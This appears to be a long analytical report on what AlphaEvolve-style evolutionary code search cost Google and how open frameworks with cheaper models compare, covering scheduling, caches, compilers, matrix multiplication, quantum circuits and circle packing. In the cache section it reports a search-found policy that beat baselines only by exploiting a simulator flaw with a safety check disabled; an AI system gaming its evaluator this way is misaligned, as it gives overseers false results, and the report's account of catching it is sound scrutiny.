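Google has not published what these searches cost or how much money they saved, so the following figures are only illustrations. An optimization pays for itself when

computing bill × fraction saved > cost of finding and deploying it.

If a search costs $1,000 and the result saves 0.7%, it breaks even on a total computing bill of $1,000/0.007, or about $143,000, over the time the optimization stays in use. Over three years, that comes to less than $48,000 a year, which many small companies spend.

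But the $1,000 doesn't include the time people spend writing the evaluator, checking the result and putting it into service. If that work costs $20,000, the break-even point rises to $3 million. This cost depends little on the size of the fleet, so it is a much bigger burden for small organizations.

The same arithmetic applies to training. A 1% saving is worth $1 million on a training run that costs $100 million, and $500 on one that costs $50,000. A day of an engineer's time could easily cost $500.

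For a company with a computing bill of $10 billion, 0.7% is $70 million. It could spend $10 million on the search and still save $60 million. Google's savings therefore don't show whether AlphaEvolve's searches were cheap or whether they had to be expensive.

Scale also helps explain why the percentages were small. Borg runs user-facing services and background jobs on the same machines. Verma and colleagues calculated that separating them would take 20–30% more machines in a typical cluster, and that rounding up the CPU and memory requests of high-priority jobs to the next power of two would take 30–50% more resources. Engineers had made these large gains by hand long before AlphaEvolve. The remaining gains were small in percentage terms, but Verma and colleagues wrote that a few percentage points of extra utilization could save millions of dollars.

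An organization that manages its computers less carefully would probably do better to copy the older ideas first. It might also get less than 0.7% from AlphaEvolve's rule. For example, if all its jobs need CPU and memory in the same proportion, the two ratios in the formula favor the same machines for every job. Recovered capacity saves money only if the operator would otherwise have to buy or rent more, so a university cluster that is half empty at night gains little from better packing.

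### What Google has reported since

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues listed four more uses of AlphaEvolve at Google: databases, processor caches, the size of compiled software and TPU design. Research papers describe two of them in much more detail, and that detail changes how impressive the headline figures look.

Spanner, Google's distributed database, first writes new data in separate batches and later merges them, so it writes the same data to storage several times. AlphaEvolve improved the heuristics for merging and reduced this repeated writing by 20%. If storing 1 GB used to cause 10 GB of writing, it would now cause 8 GB. That should reduce wear and free up capacity, but without knowing Spanner's share of Google's costs, we can't calculate the total saving.

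The claim about caches is that AlphaEvolve achieved in two days what used to take people months. A cache is a small, fast memory next to a processor, and a replacement policy decides which data to discard when it is full. The claim appears to refer to *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to write such policies and tested them in a simulator. On 11 of Google's workloads, with the processor also fetching data in advance, a policy from a two-day search let the processor complete 8.2% more instructions per clock cycle than the standard method of discarding whatever has gone unused the longest. The best earlier policy gave a 2.9% improvement.

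Designers of cache policies had given these workloads little attention. Mockingjay, the leading policy on the usual academic tests, did 9.5% worse on them than the standard method. On the usual tests, which people had studied for years, Gupta and colleagues searched for 18 days and improved on Mockingjay by only 0.9%. FunSearch's gains in bin packing followed the same pattern. The cache results come entirely from simulation, so they have not yet saved Google anything.

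AlphaEvolve led to compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching figure for an evolved inlining heuristic. A compiler inlines a function by copying its code into the place that calls it, which can make a program larger or smaller, depending on the function. Across more than ten of Google's production programs, the evolved heuristic made the compiled files 8.79% smaller on average.

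But the neural network Google already used for this decision made the files 8.52% smaller. Compared with that network, the evolved heuristic reduced file size by only about 0.3%. Its main advantage is that it is 143 lines of ordinary code, which engineers can read and maintain without building a neural network into the compiler.

Chen and colleagues started their search from a rule that never inlines anything. After a day and a half, the search had beaten the heuristic in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, by 5.23% on one internal program. A variant that left the choice of numerical settings to a conventional tuning program passed 5% in about five hours, after ten rounds with ten settings each. A search with so few rounds needs little from the language model, and most of the work is rebuilding the compiler and testing the result.

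Making programs faster was harder than making them smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best inlining heuristic left the test program 2.4% slower than LLVM's own heuristic did. The newer Gemini 3 Pro, which started from scratch, also failed to beat LLVM after about a week. When Gemini 3 Pro started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best heuristic, it finally reached a 0.61% improvement. In this case a stronger model seems to have helped, but only with a good starting point. Other results were mixed:

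- For deciding which values a program keeps in the processor's fastest storage, the search arrived at a rule that gives every value the same priority. It came within 0.15% of the existing hand-written rules.
- For choosing the cheapest of many equivalent versions of a computation, an evolved heuristic did 7% better than manually designed ones.
- For dividing a model's computation among many chips, a week of evolution produced a program about as good as the top entries in a public contest.

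Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. They quote Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, on a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that has been built into the silicon. They don't say how much the circuit saves, or whether it is the one from 2025.

### What outsiders lack

Google had several resources that an outside group would have lacked. Each could have helped Google find the optimization, trust it enough to use it, or profit from it. The entries below are judgments, because nobody has repeated Google's searches without these resources.

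| Input | Needed to find it? | Needed to trust it? | Needed to profit from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots of the fleet's workloads | Probably not; other realistic workloads might do | Yes, for use at Google | No |
| Data-center simulator | A simulator, but perhaps a simpler one | Yes, an accurate one | No |
| TPUs | Yes, for a TPU tiling rule | Yes | Yes, in large numbers |
| Kernel input shapes | Realistic shapes, but not necessarily Google's | Yes, for Gemini | Only in that the user's shapes must be similar |
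| Expert verification | No | Yes, for the circuit and the attention kernel | No |

Nothing in the scheduling formula is specific to Google, although Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads. Someone with a different set of jobs and a basic packing simulator could have scored the same function and seen that it reduces stranding. Google has even published a month of Borg's records, from May 2011. But without the workload snapshots, an outsider could not have shown that the function beats Google's own rule on Google's current jobs, and Google would have had no reason to switch without that evidence.

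An accurate simulator is harder to replace. Verma and colleagues describe one that contains the full production code for Borg's central controller and runs on saved records of real clusters. At one point their experiments with scheduling policies used 200,000 processor cores, which they call a significant investment even for Google. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether AlphaEvolve used the same simulator or how much computing its evaluations took. If those evaluations used anywhere near 200,000 cores, testing the candidates could easily have taken more computing than generating them.

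Developing the tiling heuristic required TPUs because the evaluator timed real runs. Outsiders can rent TPUs from Google, though they usually get the newest generation later than Google's own engineers. The matrix shapes are less of an obstacle, because a developer who trains a different model can record its shapes in the same way. The resulting heuristic would suit that model and might be of little use for Gemini. The attention kernel is the easiest of the four cases for an outsider to imitate, since it runs on GPUs that anyone can rent.

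Gupta and colleagues developed their cache policies from inputs that any research group could use: workload traces published by Google, a simulator common in academic research, and Mockingjay's code as the starting program. Repeating the test would still take a good deal of evaluation compute, because a single full-length simulation can take more than 12 hours on one processor, and some four-core simulations take two to four days. To save time, Gupta and colleagues scored candidates on much shorter runs, checked the best ones on longer runs, and ran many simulations in parallel on a cluster. To profit from the policy, however, a group would have to design processors or persuade a chip company to adopt it.

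Expert verification comes after the search, so it doesn't limit who can find an optimization, but it can determine whether a discovery is real. One of the policies in the ArchAgent experiments appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% and 4% in two standard tests by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. When the policy left certain data out of the cache, the data vanished instead of going to main memory, which saved the processor a lot of work. A real chip that did this would lose its users' data. The simulator had a check for this, but it was switched off in the fast version that the search needed. Gupta and colleagues also had to inspect the final policies by hand to make sure that engineers could build them and that they stayed within the storage limit. A small group can do this kind of checking if it includes someone who understands processors well.

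## How much did AlphaEvolve depend on strong models and large budgets?

AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. Novikov and colleagues don't report what share of calls went to each model.

Both Gemini 2.0 models that AlphaEvolve used are now far behind the frontier. Google has reached Gemini 4, and the best open-weight models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones, so they are well ahead of Gemini 2.0 Pro. If AlphaEvolve needed a model as good as Gemini 2.0 Pro, anyone with suitable hardware can now run one. Small groups would still be at a disadvantage only if these searches need the best model available at the time.

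### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result came from the same task that Google DeepMind later used to test the importance of the stronger model.

The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of numbers, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for real and complex numbers. (In arithmetic with only 0 and 1, an earlier DeepMind system had already reached 47.)

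Every method of this kind computes some number *r* of products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the products. The weights are correct if

Σ<sub>i=1..r</sub> u<sub>i</sub> ⊗ v<sub>i</sub> ⊗ w<sub>i</sub> = T,

where *u<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>i</sub>* list the weights that product *i* gives to the two matrices, *w<sub>i</sub>* lists its weights in the answer, and *T* is a fixed three-dimensional table of 0s and 1s that represents matrix multiplication. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every combination of entries. With *r* = 48, there are 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 unknown weights and 16<sup>3</sup> = 4,096 equations for them to satisfy.

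AlphaEvolve's language models rewrote a program that searched for the weights, rather than proposing the weights themselves. They started from a standard program that chose random weights and then used gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments, to bring the sum closer to *T*. The evaluator ran each candidate program on several matrix sizes, from several random starting points, and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached them. It also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers so that a success was exact.

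The 15 changes that led to the 48-multiplication method added, among other things, random noise to keep the search from settling too early, a penalty for weights far from whole or half numbers, and a step that occasionally replaced weights at random. Programs evolved this way beat the best known method for 14 matrix sizes. For some sizes, the researchers improved the results by adding their own ideas to the starting program, but the 4×4 result came from a simple starting program.

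### What others did with the 4×4 result

AlphaEvolve's method needs complex numbers, which are slower to multiply than real ones. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed that requirement soon afterwards. They used the fact that

(U<sup>−1</sup>AV)(V<sup>−1</sup>BW) = U<sup>−1</sup>(AB)W

for any invertible matrices *U*, *V* and *W*. Each choice of the three turns one method for multiplying *A* and *B* into another with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues found a choice that makes every weight a fraction, so the method works in any number system that allows division by 2. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, which takes 63 multiplications, compared with the previous 66.

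This improvement came from algebra and from the weights Google DeepMind had published. Dumas and colleagues also mention in a footnote that an earlier work had announced a similar 48-multiplication result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been the first.

Fast matrix multiplication methods tend to produce larger rounding errors than the ordinary method. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) presents another 48-multiplication variant that reduces these errors.

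Going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves about 2%. Applying the method to blocks within blocks saves more. Four levels, enough for 256×256 matrices, save about 8% of the multiplications. For *n*-by-*n* matrices, the number of operations grows as *n*<sup>2.792</sup>, compared with *n*<sup>2.807</sup> for Strassen's method.

Methods with much lower exponents exist for very large matrices. In October 2026 OpenAI published one with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November that no method can do better. The previous best exponent was about 2.37, so AlphaEvolve's method never held the record for large matrices, and it is of interest mainly for small, fixed sizes.

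Even there, additions can outweigh the saving in multiplications. The first version by Dumas and colleagues takes about 10.8*n*<sup>2.792</sup> operations in total, compared with about 7*n*<sup>2.807</sup> for Strassen's original method, so it needs fewer operations only when *n* is in the trillions. Representing the matrices differently lowers the 10.8 to 7. So the 4×4 result saves little computing, and it matters here mainly as a hard problem on which researchers can compare models and methods.

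### The ablation experiments

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse the rest performs. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on the search for faster matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

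| Part removed | What the researchers used instead | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The same starting program in every prompt | Both |
| Context | Prompts without background on the problem | Both |
| Meta-prompts | No instructions written and improved by the model itself | Matrix multiplication |
| Whole-file editing | Changes to the loss function only, the part that measures error | Matrix multiplication |
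| The larger model | One small model alone | Matrix multiplication |

Novikov and colleagues ran each version of AlphaEvolve three times with different random seeds and plotted its average score against the fraction of the compute budget used. The complete system did best on both tasks, and they conclude that every part made a significant difference.

The curve for the small model is the only direct evidence in the white paper that AlphaEvolve benefits from strong models. On a hard numerical task, with the same search framework, a small model alone did worse than the usual mix of models. FunSearch's comparison of StarCoder with Codey showed a smaller difference, possibly because FunSearch's model had to write a few lines of arithmetic, whereas AlphaEvolve's models had to redesign a whole optimization program.

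But the experiment can't show how strong a model has to be. Novikov and colleagues don't name the small model, didn't try it on the kissing number problem, and report no test of an open-weight model. A single comparison between two setups also can't establish their claim, elsewhere in the white paper, that AlphaEvolve "performs increasingly better as the underlying LLM improves".

The experiment also changed both the strength and the variety of the models at once. The normal system uses two different models, and part of its advantage may come from the variety of their suggestions. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test the strong model alone or two different small models together.

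The scores are also hard to interpret because each curve averages over many matrix sizes. A lower average could mean that the small model was slightly worse on every size, or that it matched the full system on most sizes and failed badly on a few. The curve doesn't show whether the small model would have found the 48-multiplication method.

The white paper also doesn't define the compute budget on the horizontal axis. If the budget is measured in candidate programs, the small model's searches cost less than the full system's and could have run longer for the same money. If it is measured in money or machine time, the comparison is fairer.

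### What the searches cost

AlphaEvolve is known for efficiency because it needs thousands of model calls, where FunSearch needed millions. Evaluating the candidates takes additional compute, and Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible.

For many of the mathematical problems, each candidate was a search program that ran for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds. These two figures give very different totals for a search with 5,000 candidates, close to the roughly 6,000 in one of Klarna's runs. The last column assumes a price of 5 cents per hour for one processor core.

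| Testing per candidate | Total for 5,000 candidates | Cost at 5 cents an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | About 1,400 hours | $70 |
| 100 hours | 500,000 hours | $25,000 |

If the 500,000 hours were on accelerator chips at $2 an hour, they would cost $1 million. A university group could easily afford the cheapest of these searches, but few groups could afford the most expensive, even though all the searches make the same number of calls to the model.

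Staged testing, in which only promising candidates go on to the costly tests, can reduce the larger figures a great deal. Suppose that all 5,000 candidates get a six-minute test, the best 500 get a five-hour test, and the best 50 get the full 100 hours. The total is

5,000 × 0.1 + 500 × 5 + 50 × 100 = 8,000 hours,

which is 1.6% of 500,000. The saving depends on early tests that predict the later results. If a program's advantage appears only in the full test, staged testing may throw away the best candidate.

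Long tests also take up calendar time, because each change builds on the one before. Fifteen successive changes with 100 hours of testing each would take 1,500 hours, or about two months, on a single machine. If 100 machines shared each test, the same work would take 15 hours. Both use 1,500 machine-hours, so a group with fewer computers could run the same search if it were willing to wait.

Novikov and colleagues don't give the total cost of any search or say how many candidates or hours of testing the 4×4 result took, so the figures above are a range of possibilities, not an estimate of what Google DeepMind spent.

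### Cheap models against expensive ones

Georgiev and colleagues published better evidence on costs in November 2025. They compared a strong language model with a much smaller one that cost about 1/15 as much per input token and 1/30 as much per output token. Most of their tests used a single autocorrelation problem. Autocorrelation here measures how strongly a function overlaps with a shifted, mirrored copy of itself.

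The problem asks for a function *f*, never negative, that makes the following ratio as small as possible:

max<sub>t</sub> ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx / (∫ f(x) dx)<sup>2</sup>,

where *f* is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. A constant function gives a ratio of 2. A simple formula gives π/2, about 1.571, which at one point mathematicians believed was the best possible. Before AlphaEvolve the record was about 1.510, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.5053. Scoring a function takes very little computing, so the problem suits experiments with many repeated runs.

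In 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same results. But each call cost so much less that the cheapest way to beat the earlier record was to use it in many runs. Georgiev and colleagues put the total cost of the model calls at a few dollars.

On harder problems the gap between the models was usually wider, and sometimes extra calls did not close it. For example, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions for the Nikodym problem, where the aim is to make a Nikodym set as small as possible. In two dimensions, this is a set of points in a *q*-by-*q* grid, with arithmetic that wraps around at the edges, such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the set.

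However, Georgiev and colleagues found that searches using only expensive models sometimes did worse than searches that occasionally used cheaper ones as well. They suggest that a weaker model contributes different ideas, even if its ideas are worse on average. This makes it more likely that the white paper's small-model experiment did worse partly because it lost this variety.

Whether a cheap model saves money overall also depends on the cost of testing, because twice as many calls mean twice as many candidates to test. Let *p* be the price of one call to the expensive model, *p/k* the price of one call to the cheap model, and *e* the cost of testing one candidate. If the cheap model needs twice as many candidates, it is the better buy when

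2(p/k + e) < p + e, or e < p(1 − 2/k).

If the cheap model is 15 to 30 times cheaper per call but needs two candidates to match one from the expensive model, it saves money only when testing a candidate costs less than about 0.9 times the price of a call to the expensive model. For example, if that call costs 6 cents, the cheap model is 15 times cheaper, and each test takes 1,000 seconds at 5 cents an hour, one candidate from the expensive model costs 7.4 cents and two from the cheap model cost 3.6 cents. If each test takes 100 hours, the totals are $5.06 for the expensive model and $10.01 for the cheap one.

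So strong models are most valuable when testing is expensive. A company that tests candidates on real chips or in a large simulator has good reason to pay for the best model, even if a weaker one would eventually find the same program. A mathematician whose evaluator runs in minutes has much less reason. The calculation assumes that the cheap model needs only twice as many candidates, as it did on one fairly easy problem. A higher ratio would favor the expensive model.

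### Parallel runs and expert advice

Georgiev and colleagues also varied the number of parallel threads, which are copies of the search that run at the same time and share their best results. On the autocorrelation problem, they averaged 100 experiments with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10, and 10 with 20. Searches with 20 threads beat the earlier record much sooner than searches with 2, but they made more model calls in total, so the same result cost more. The researchers recommend many threads for quick answers and fewer threads, run for longer, to save money.

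At least on this problem, a large budget for parallel computing mainly made results come faster. That speed matters more to a company that wants to deploy an optimization this month than to a small group with one problem and plenty of time.

Good advice from a person sometimes helped more than extra computing power. When *q* is a square number, mathematicians already knew how to build a Nikodym set that leaves out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> of the *q*<sup>2</sup> points in the grid. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out about *q* log *q*. Georgiev and colleagues then reran the experiment with a prompt that said it was possible to leave out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points, without explaining how. AlphaEvolve improved immediately and eventually found several constructions that matched the known one. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint raised the number of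 omitted points from about 94,000 to about a million.

That hint was available only because someone had already solved the problem. On open problems, an expert can still suggest promising approaches, and Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. They also say they stopped where they did because of human time and the length of the paper, not computing. Two of the four researchers, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, are university mathematicians, so this expertise is not exclusive to large AI companies. It is still scarce, though, and is left out of budgets that include only computing costs.

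### What Google DeepMind uses now

AlphaEvolve is still used for hard scientific problems. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it suggested circuits for molecular simulations on Google's Willow quantum processor with ten times less error than conventionally optimized ones. Other groups also still get results from loops in which a model proposes solutions and a program scores them. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) at Harvard University and Anthropic used such a loop to design circuits for eight tasks. For seven of the tasks, the new circuits needed fewer qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) and fewer of the most resource-intensive operations than the best earlier designs.

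In November 2026, however, Google DeepMind published *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026). This work relied on a much more elaborate system, in which teams of agents ran on Gemini 4 Carbon. Each agent was a language model that worked through a long task by itself, using simulators and other software. Sergey Shirobokov also worked on AlphaEvolve.

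The main difficulty was the evaluator. Many useful quantum programs are too large to run on today's quantum computers or simulate on ordinary ones, so nobody can score them by testing. The researchers required proofs instead. For each problem, they wrote a specification in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The specification stated what the program had to do and how to count the resources it used. The agents had to supply a program, its resource count, and proofs that both were correct. A separate checker then made sure that the agents had not changed the specification or added assumptions.

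Each researcher set up a team, either a single agent or a hierarchy of specialists. The teams shared a wiki with the best verified program for each problem, reusable pieces of proof, and notes on failed ideas. By default, a new program had to use at least 5% fewer resources than the current best to replace it. Every four hours, the teams held a "conference" on an online forum, where agents proposed ideas and criticized one another's.

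Shirobokov and colleagues measured the quantum resources needed for most of the problems as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that is resource-intensive on error-corrected quantum computers.

| Problem | Best earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the arcsine function | More than 1.08 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 3.70 × 10<sup>5</sup> | More than 290 times |
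| Energy that particles lose in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4.59 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 11.8 times |
| Light-driven motion in a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 6.06 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 4.37 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 2.49 times |

On a fifth problem, searching a list with several queries at once, they reduced the expected number of rounds by a factor of up to 2.57. The programs for the three scientific problems are still too demanding for the first error-corrected quantum computers, so none of these savings has lowered computing costs yet.

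The new proof system contributed little to the largest reduction. An ordinary computer can check arcsine programs within seconds if they use only certain operations. The agents used this test to cut the cost to 4.15 × 10<sup>5</sup>, about 1/260 of the earlier figure. Proofs then allowed them to use other operations, which reduced the cost by a further 11%. The three scientific problems had no such quick test and depended on proofs throughout.

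Shirobokov and colleagues also attributed 61% of the improvement, on average across the three scientific problems, to ideas from within a team, 24% to conferences and 15% to the wiki. The share from other teams ranged from 13% on the fusion problem to 63% on the enzyme problem. For the 47-atom molecule, the best program passed between teams eight times, and the final version combined techniques from three teams.

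These figures suggest that exchanging ideas helped, but a single team with the same total computing might have found some of those ideas too. The paper's main results compare the new programs with earlier published ones, not with programs found by a weaker model or a single AlphaEvolve-style loop given the same specifications. Google DeepMind has released its Lean library, the specifications and the verified programs, so outside groups can try that comparison with other models.

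## Can open models match AlphaEvolve's mathematical results?

Researchers outside Google have built several open systems that work like AlphaEvolve and tested them mainly on mathematical problems from its white paper. These problems suit small groups because anyone can check an answer, and testing a candidate program often takes only minutes on an ordinary processor.

In such a system, the search framework can be open, meaning anyone can use its code, and the language model can be open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Many open frameworks send their prompts to closed models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. When such a combination succeeds, it shows that outsiders can rebuild the search loop, but they may still depend on a frontier developer for the model.

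### Packing 26 circles

The most common test is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The circles can have different sizes. If circle *i* has its center at (*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*) and radius *r<sub>i</sub>*, the task is to maximize Σ r<sub>i</sub> subject to

r<sub>i</sub> ≤ x<sub>i</sub> ≤ 1 − r<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub> ≤ y<sub>i</sub> ≤ 1 − r<sub>i</sub>, and √((x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (y<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>j</sub>)<sup>2</sup>) ≥ r<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>j</sub>

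for every circle and every pair of circles. The first two conditions keep the circles inside the square, and the last keeps them from overlapping.

A standard solver can find the best radii for any given set of centers almost instantly, so the hard part is choosing the centers. One simple arrangement is a 5-by-5 grid of circles with radius 0.1, plus a small circle in one of the gaps. The radii in the grid add up to 2.5, and the small circle has radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.041, so the total is about 2.541. The best known arrangements are less regular and reach about 2.636.

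*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the record before AlphaEvolve as 2.634. AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.635863, an improvement of about 0.07%. Several systems have since reached 2.635983, which is about 0.005% higher. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) gives that figure as the current record on Packomania, a website that tracks packing problems.

Some of these scores come from slightly different rules. OpenEvolve's evaluator allows circles to overlap by up to a millionth, while AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap. Shrinking all 26 radii by a millionth would remove any such overlap and lower the total by 0.000026. AlphaEvolve's score is 0.00012 below the current record, so the looser rule does not explain why later systems did better.

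### OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma released in 2025, was the first open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. It has the same main parts, including islands and a MAP-Elites grid. For the circle problem, OpenEvolve first prompts the model for a good arrangement, then for a program that searches for better ones and may start from the arrangement already found.

*Squeeze Evolve* (2026) lists OpenEvolve's score as 2.634292, and *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports that the search took 460 rounds. That score roughly matches the record from before AlphaEvolve and is about 0.06% below AlphaEvolve's. Both of OpenEvolve's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were closed.

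ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, aims to waste fewer candidates. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe how it chooses a parent program. The probability of choosing program *i* is proportional to

σ(λ(F<sub>i</sub> − F<sub>median</sub>)) × 1/(1 + N<sub>i</sub>),

where *F<sub>i</sub>* is its score, *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of programs already derived from it, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly high scores count. If two programs have the same score and one has nine offspring while the other has none, the unused one is ten times as likely to be chosen.

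ShinkaEvolve also tries to discard near-duplicates before testing them. It represents each new program's content as a list of numbers and compares that list with those of earlier programs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different.

The system also learns which language models to use. It credits a model only when a program the model wrote beats both its parent and the initial program, and it gives disproportionately more credit for large improvements. It then calls the successful models more often but still uses the others sometimes.

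ShinkaEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's circle-packing score within 150 candidate programs and reached 2.635983. Its best program places the circles along a spiral, adjusts them by gradient-based optimization, and makes random changes to escape poor arrangements. But it used closed models, which *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lists as Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1.

In Lange and colleagues' ablations, rejecting near-duplicates helped a lot, but the extra check by a language model added little. Adapting the choice of model worked only slightly better than using all the models equally often.

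They also tried ShinkaEvolve on three tasks outside mathematics:

- They evolved a procedure for answering competition mathematics questions with GPT-4.1 nano, a small closed model. After 75 generations, the best version used seven model calls per question: three attempts, three reviews and a final synthesis. It did better than hand-designed procedures and also helped other models.
- Starting from another AI system's solutions to ten programming contests, they raised the scores by about 2.3% on average. One solution would have moved from fifth place to second. The new programs stayed close to the old ones.
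- They improved a formula used in training mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. The formula discourages a model from overusing some experts. ShinkaEvolve added a penalty for experts that receive almost no text.

The mixture-of-experts task resembles the work of a large AI developer, but it needed only 30 candidates. To score each one, Lange and colleagues trained a small model (82 million active parameters) on 2 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token), that takes about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, or a few hours on one A100 chip. All 30 tests might cost a few hundred dollars. The new formula kept its advantage in a model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on almost 30 billion tokens. It has not been tested at the scale of a frontier model.

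### CodeEvolve

*CodeEvolve* directly compares open-weight and closed models within one open framework. The system, from the Brazilian financial company Inter&Co and two universities, produces candidate programs in two ways. To refine a good program, it shows the model that program and several of its ancestors. To explore, it picks a program at random and has a model rewrite the prompt before asking for a change. In both cases, the prompt can include other programs whose ideas the model may borrow. When progress stalls, CodeEvolve explores more often.

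For the circle problem, the initial prompt described the task and gave AlphaEvolve's score as the target. The best rewritten prompt added a long list of possible approaches, such as starting from a regular lattice and improving it numerically. The evolved program starts from a hexagonal grid of slightly undersized circles, an idea that came from one of the borrowed programs, according to a comment in the code.

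Using only Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 calls, for about $6. With two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed about 400 calls and just under $35. On the same problem with 32 circles, the best runs cost $2.10 with Qwen and $17.20 with Gemini. The Qwen runs scored slightly higher on both tasks.

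These figures leave out the cost of testing. If testing one candidate costs *e* dollars, Qwen is the cheaper choice for 26 circles when

6.20 + 900e < 34.50 + 400e, or e < 0.057.

Each test could run for at most a minute, which costs less than a tenth of a cent at 5 cents per core-hour. Gemini would be better value only if each test took more than about an hour on one core.

CodeEvolve also tested four other models on the 32-circle problem. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all reached 2.93957, as Qwen did in a separate set of runs. The open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker model, stopped at 2.93535 but also reached 2.93957 after another 50 rounds of search. Since five models reached the same score, it is probably at or very near the maximum.

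The framework also made a difference. On 32 circles, removing CodeEvolve's special components left it below AlphaEvolve's score. CodeEvolve's developers also ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with Qwen on 26 circles, three times each and with similar budgets. The best scores were 2.6245 for OpenEvolve and 2.6155 for ShinkaEvolve, compared with 2.63598 for CodeEvolve. ShinkaEvolve's original record therefore doesn't show what it can do with an open-weight model. However, CodeEvolve's developers probably knew how to configure their own system better than the other two.

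### ThetaEvolve and test-time training

Test-time training, which AlphaEvolve does not use, updates the model's parameters while it works on a problem, so the model itself can become better at proposing improvements.

Wang and colleagues built this into an open framework called ThetaEvolve, which has one small model and a store of up to 10,000 programs. OpenEvolve's default store holds 70. Each step of training works as follows:

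1. The framework picks 32 parent programs from the store.
2. The model writes 16 replies for each parent, which gives 512 candidate programs.
3. The evaluator scores them. A reply that contains no edit gets −0.4, an edit that changes nothing gets −0.3, a program that produces no solution gets −0.2, and an invalid solution gets −0.1. The system also penalizes copies of programs already in the store.
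4. The training method, GRPO, compares each reply with the other 15 for the same parent.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make replies like the better ones more likely and replies like the worse ones less likely.
6. The new programs go into the store, and the next step begins.

In the usual form of GRPO, the comparison in step 4 gives reply *j* the value

A<sub>j</sub> = (r<sub>j</sub> − mean(r)) / sd(r),

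where *r* stands for the 16 scores and sd is their standard deviation. If all 16 replies get the same score, every *A<sub>j</sub>* is set to zero and the model learns nothing from them. A problem that is far too hard therefore gives no useful training signal. Evolution helps because it supplies better starting points, from which the next improvement is within reach. When Wang and colleagues always started from the initial program, training did much worse than an ordinary evolutionary search with no training at all.

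They tested two open-weight models on the circle problem, with three runs for each version:

| Model | Training | Steps | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | No | 100 | 2.635954 | 2.635983 |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | 65 | 2.635984 | 2.635986 |
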